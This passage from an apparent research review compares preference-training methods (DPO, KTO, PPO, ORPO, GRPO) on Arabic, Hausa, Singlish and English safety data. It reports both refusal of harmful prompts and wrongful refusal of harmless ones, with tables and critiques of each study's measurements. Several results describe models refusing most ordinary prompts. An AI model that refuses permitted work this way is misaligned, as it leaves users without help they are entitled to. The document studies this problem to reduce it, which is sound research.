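Removing the safe prompts from KTO raised wrongful refusals from 1.0% to 30.6%. On the unsafe prompts alone, KTO and DPO differed by less than 7 points, so the choice of prompts mattered far more here than the choice between these two losses. Adding KTO after SFT on good answers to both kinds of prompt improved results only slightly.

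The abstract claims a 99% reduction in toxicity, but a fall from 50.5% to 8.7% is a reduction of 83%. The larger figure probably comes from the refusal rate. The 8.7% is also doubtful. The model refused 99.6% of the same prompts, so at least 8.3% of them must have received an answer that was counted as both a refusal and toxic. The toxicity classifier may have labeled refusals as toxic because they repeated an offensive word.

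### Adding harmless prompts

DPO can also train on harmless prompts if each one has two answers. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) tried this with five models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on 1,254 harmful and 10,823 harmless Arabic prompts and used Qwen3Guard, a 4-billion-parameter classifier, to identify refusals.

After 10 steps of SFT on refusals alone, with 32 examples per step, Llama-3-8B and ALLaM-7B refused almost every harmless prompt. Qwen2.5-3B took longer, but refused 83% of them after 30 steps. One-sided data can therefore make a model refuse almost everything under SFT as well as under a preference loss.

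Mixing in helpful answers prevented the collapse. With 5% refusals in the SFT data, Qwen2.5-3B refused 92.8% of harmful prompts, up from 71.1% before training. But it also refused 22.6% of harmless ones, up from 9.5%. With 30% refusals, it refused 96.3% of harmful prompts and 35.3% of harmless ones.

The DPO stage used 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless prompts. For the harmful ones, a refusal was always preferred to a harmful answer. For the harmless ones, the researchers made two versions: the first ranked two helpful answers, and the second preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of harmless prompts refused and the second is the percentage of harmful prompts refused:

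| Model | Before training | After SFT | DPO with two helpful answers | DPO with a helpful answer over a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |
| ALLaM-7B | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
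| Fanar-1-9B | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | not measured |

(These DPO runs used files that alternated harmful and harmless pairs. Another run of the second version on Qwen2.5-7B gave 13.7% and 89.5%.)

DPO made both Qwen models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts less often, and made Llama and Fanar refuse both more often. In most cases it did not help the model distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The gap between the two refusal rates grew only in Qwen2.5-7B, from 73.8 to 75.6 points in the second version. It shrank from 70.2 to 68.2 in Qwen2.5-3B and from 70.8 to 64.9 in Llama-3-8B.

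The second version penalises wrongful refusals directly, but it did not consistently reduce them. Compared with the first version, it lowered them by about one point in Qwen2.5-7B and ALLaM, made no difference in Qwen2.5-3B and raised them by three points in Llama. This is evidence that the content of the pairs doesn't explain all the results. One possible reason is that the harmless pairs came from general chat data, while wrongful refusals mostly concern harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as questions about medicine doses. Learning to answer ordinary questions may not teach a model to answer these.

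Chance also affected the results. In one run of the first version, Llama-3-8B refused 74.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 28.3% and 29.5% in two other runs on the same pairs. The files listed the pairs in different orders, but the training code shuffled them by default, so file order probably doesn't explain the difference. Zbib and colleagues ran each of these versions only once.

The classifier's errors are about as large as many of the changes in refusal rate. On a balanced sample of audited answers, its labels gave refusal rates of 16.7% for harmless prompts and 82.0% for harmful ones, while human reviewers' labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%. Some of this error cancels when the same classifier scores every version of a model, but only if DPO doesn't change how the model words its refusals.

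A drop in the refusal rate also doesn't mean an equal rise in harmful answers. Of 44 audited answers that didn't properly refuse a harmful prompt, 25 were harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused replies or safe redirections. DPO lowered Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate on harmful prompts by about 7 points. If the same proportion held for that model, its rate of harmful answers would rise by roughly 4 points.

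Refusals learned in one form of a language may not carry over to another. The harmful training prompts were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written form. On harmful prompts in Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters), SFT raised Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate only from 22.9% to 34.8%.

### A gain that may be a return to the starting model

The most striking result in favour of DPO comes from Hausa, a West African language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3,000 translated safety examples that people had corrected, with or without another 7,000 uncorrected machine translations. Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless prompts:

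| Training | Harmful prompts counted as refused | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness on harmless prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100% | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| SFT, corrected data | 100% | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| SFT, all data | 100% | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

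After SFT on the corrected data, DPO cut wrongful refusals from 40.5% to 11.0% with no apparent loss of safety. But the starting model had almost the same rates as the DPO model, because it could barely write Hausa. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, it described the shop in broken sentences. Under the judge's instructions, any harmless reply counted as safe, so the first column includes many answers that don't refuse.

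After DPO, the model scored close to its starting point on every measure. In the sample answers, the starting model and both DPO models switched to Chinese when asked what "dahu" means, while both SFT models answered in Hausa. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the drop in fluency to DPO's loss function, which rewards only the relative probability of two answers.

That could explain some deterioration, but DPO is unlikely to recreate the original model's answers by accident. A simpler explanation is that the DPO runs started from the original weights without the small LoRA matrices that SFT had trained. That would also explain why pairs about harmful prompts reduced wrongful refusals here but increased them in Singlish. The published results don't show whether this happened, and until someone checks, the fall from 40.5% to 11.0% is weak evidence that DPO makes refusals more selective.

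The SFT results are easier to interpret. Adding the uncorrected translations reduced wrongful refusals by 16 points and improved the language, so a larger, noisier data set was more useful than the corrected one alone. The helpfulness scores are less reliable. For example, the judge rated an answer as helpful even though it described dahu, a food made from millet, as an animal-care organisation.

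### DPO on general preferences

Developers often run DPO on UltraFeedback or similar data, where the preferred answer is usually the more helpful one. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, measured how this affects refusals a model has already learned. They made several copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, then trained all but one on another 500 million tokens, using a different kind of text for each.

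Every copy then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, including some refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. The researchers ran both stages with three seeds. They identified refusals by matching phrases and checked the results with WildGuard, a trained classifier, which agreed on 97–99% of the answers.

The first three rows of the table give the number of percentage points by which DPO reduced the refusal rate on harmful prompts:

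| Measure | No extra pretraining | Extra web text | Extra safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| Loss on BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| Loss on XSTest's harmful prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average refusal rate after SFT | 87.6% | 89.5% | 88.2% |
| Average refusal rate after DPO | 49.8% | 57.3% | 64.2% |

The copy without extra pretraining lost more than two-fifths of its refusals after DPO, which was not meant to affect safety here. The loss was smallest on AdvBench, where the requests are openly harmful. It was largest on XSTest, where harmful questions differ from harmless ones by only a few words, so refusals of borderline requests are probably the easiest to lose.

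A likely explanation is that the model uses the same parameters to answer ordinary and harmful questions. An update that makes it answer ordinary questions more fully also affects its answers to harmful ones, and no preference pair counteracts this. This differs from the collapse that Razin and colleagues observed, where DPO lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another.

Training that never rewards refusals can evidently erode them even without the preference pairs used in DPO. Lu and colleagues also trained two of the copies with GRPO to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the copy with extra web text and by 6.1 points in the one with extra safety text, although a KL penalty kept both close to the SFT model.

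Human labels gave little protection, if any. In another experiment, the researchers used votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, instead of UltraFeedback's AI labels. The web-text copy lost 9.1 points in about 160 steps with human labels and 32.2 points in 469 steps with AI labels, or 5.7 and 6.9 points per 100 steps. The two data sets also contain different prompts and answers, so this small difference in rate can't be attributed to the labellers.

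The web-text copy also learned little from DPO on UltraFeedback. After training, it ranked the preferred answer first in only 49.3% of held-out pairs, which is no better than chance.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a finished model. After 49 billion tokens, the copies scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. When the researchers repeated the experiment from a checkpoint at about 4 trillion tokens, the web-text copy still refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts, 70.9% of BeaverTails prompts and 84.7% of XSTest's harmful prompts after DPO. These average 85%, so DPO can't have lowered the average refusal rate by more than 15 points.

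### What the model read last

All the copies refused at similar rates after SFT, so a developer testing them at that stage would have had little reason to prefer one. The safety text still reduced the later loss by 8.2 points compared with web text. The safety text described harmful situations and contained unsafe drafts with critiques or revisions, much like what models write in constitutional AI.

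Stock refusal phrases don't explain the benefit of the safety text. Another copy of the model was trained on essays and guidelines about how AI should behave, which contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, but it wasn't consistently protected. Mathematical text and a second collection of web text didn't help either, while synthetic educational text helped on some tests.

The order of the training texts also affected how much DPO reduced refusals. The researchers trained two copies of a model on the same web and safety text in opposite orders. With the safety text last, DPO reduced refusals by 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. With the safety text first, it reduced them by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points.

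The protection also appeared in Pythia-1B, which lost an average of 25.3 points after web text and 10.5 after safety text. But it depends on how much other text the model has been trained on. In OLMo 2, the advantage of safety text shrank from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens (measured before test prompts that overlapped with the safety text were removed) to about 0.5 at 4 trillion. A developer who downloads a finished model therefore can't expect much protection from adding 500 million tokens of safety text.

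Some of the preserved refusals were unwanted. After DPO, the safety-text copy of OLMo 2 also refused more of OR-Bench's hard but harmless prompts than the web-text copy did. The safety text had preserved a general tendency to refuse, but the two copies' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by WildGuard.

### Refusals the model writes itself

Developers can also include refusals in the general preference data. Bilibili did so for Index-1.9B, a Chinese and English model with 1.9 billion parameters outside its embedding layers. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DPO on more than 100,000 pairs for writing, instruction following and safety. For the safety pairs, the SFT model produced the rejected answers. The developers compared two sources for the preferred refusals: a collection written by people, and the SFT model with a system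 prompt telling it to refuse.

Li and colleagues chose the model's own refusals over human-written ones. The human-written refusals had high perplexity under the SFT model, meaning that the model gave their tokens low probabilities on average. They reported that training on the human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities.

One reason to expect this is that the gradient pushes harder on unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 2% gets a push of 0.98, while one at 60% gets 0.40. Training on an unfamiliar refusal therefore changes the model more, and the changes can spread to other prompts.

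The wording of a refusal may matter as much as its perplexity. For a prompt about how to make a computer virus, the human-written refusal consists of an apology, a statement that the model can't answer for now and an invitation to ask another question, all of which would fit any prompt. The model's own refusal mentions computer viruses and starts to explain what they are. In the earlier experiment with refusal statements and reasons, generic statements also led to more wrongful refusals.

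The report gives no refusal rates for either method, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It compares results before and after DPO only for general ability, where the average score on an internal test rose from 2.295 to 2.318 out of 3.

Developers who use self-written refusals should also keep only the prompts that the SFT model answers harmfully. If the model already refuses a request, the pair contrasts two similar refusals, as in the experiment by Razin and colleagues.

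### The same data with different losses

If the content of the pairs explained everything, methods trained on the same data would be equally safe. Janiak and colleagues found large differences in LLaMA 7B. They started from a model after SFT on ordinary instructions and trained it with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO on 9,686 instruction examples and 10,796 safety examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that each model wrongly accepted, at a low sampling temperature:

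| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (same source as the training data) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, no safety data | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |

The four preference methods differ by at most 6 points on prompts from the same source as the training data but range from 0.4% to 50.1% on DataAdvisor, so testing only on familiar prompts would have hidden most of the difference.

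The SFT row can't show whether DPO is safer than SFT, because the SFT model wasn't trained on any safety examples. ORPO's results hint that DPO is safer, since ORPO's loss includes the SFT loss on the preferred answers and its results were the weakest of the four. But ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's and its regularisation constant was five times as large, so these settings may explain part of the gap.

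PPO's reward model could score safer answers higher, but using it only to choose among the SFT model's answers was much less effective than training with it. Janiak and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each DataAdvisor prompt from the SFT model at a temperature of 1 and kept the one with the highest reward. That answer was unsafe for 74% of prompts, compared with 2% after PPO with the same reward model. Repeated updates can make safe answers common even when the starting model rarely produces them.

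Models trained with each method refused no more than about 2% of ordinary instructions at the low temperature. Those instructions weren't chosen to resemble harmful requests, so the models might still refuse many of the safe prompts in XSTest, which were. When tuning PPO, the researchers kept the KL divergence below 6 because wrongful refusals rose steeply when it went higher.

The methods also differed in what they offered after refusing. DPO most often suggested a safe alternative, which would be useful to someone asking about self-harm, but it also wrote unnecessarily long answers to ordinary questions. PPO best balanced suggesting alternatives with keeping answers short. The judge model compared the BeaverTails and DataAdvisor answers with references that it had written and people had corrected, so it may have favoured answers in its own style.

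### What is missing for IPO and RLAIF

None of these safety comparisons includes IPO. Razin and colleagues ran IPO in their refusal experiment on Gemma-2B-IT, but they did so to study likelihood displacement rather than to compare the safety of different methods.

In a long training run, IPO might lead to fewer wrongful refusals than DPO because its target is finite. DPO keeps pushing on refusal pairs, which could also affect harmless prompts. IPO would still need harmless prompts in its data for the same reason as DPO. Repeating the Singlish experiment with IPO, with and without harmless pairs, would be a direct test.

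The evidence on RLAIF is scattered across studies with different designs. OLMo 2 refused less often after DPO on AI labels, but the labeller had no instruction to favour refusals. The constitutional AI experiment on Llama 3-8B used instructions that called for less harmful answers, but it didn't separate the effects of SFT and DPO. Pant's OPT-350M study tested only SFT and DPO.

No published study appears to train one small model with each of SFT, DPO, IPO and RLAIF and compare the results on safety. Any ranking of the four must therefore combine experiments with different models, prompts and judges. In the Singlish experiment, removing the safe prompts changed wrongful refusals by 30 points, and on DataAdvisor the choice of method changed unsafe answers by 50 points. Differences of that size between studies could easily reverse the ranking.
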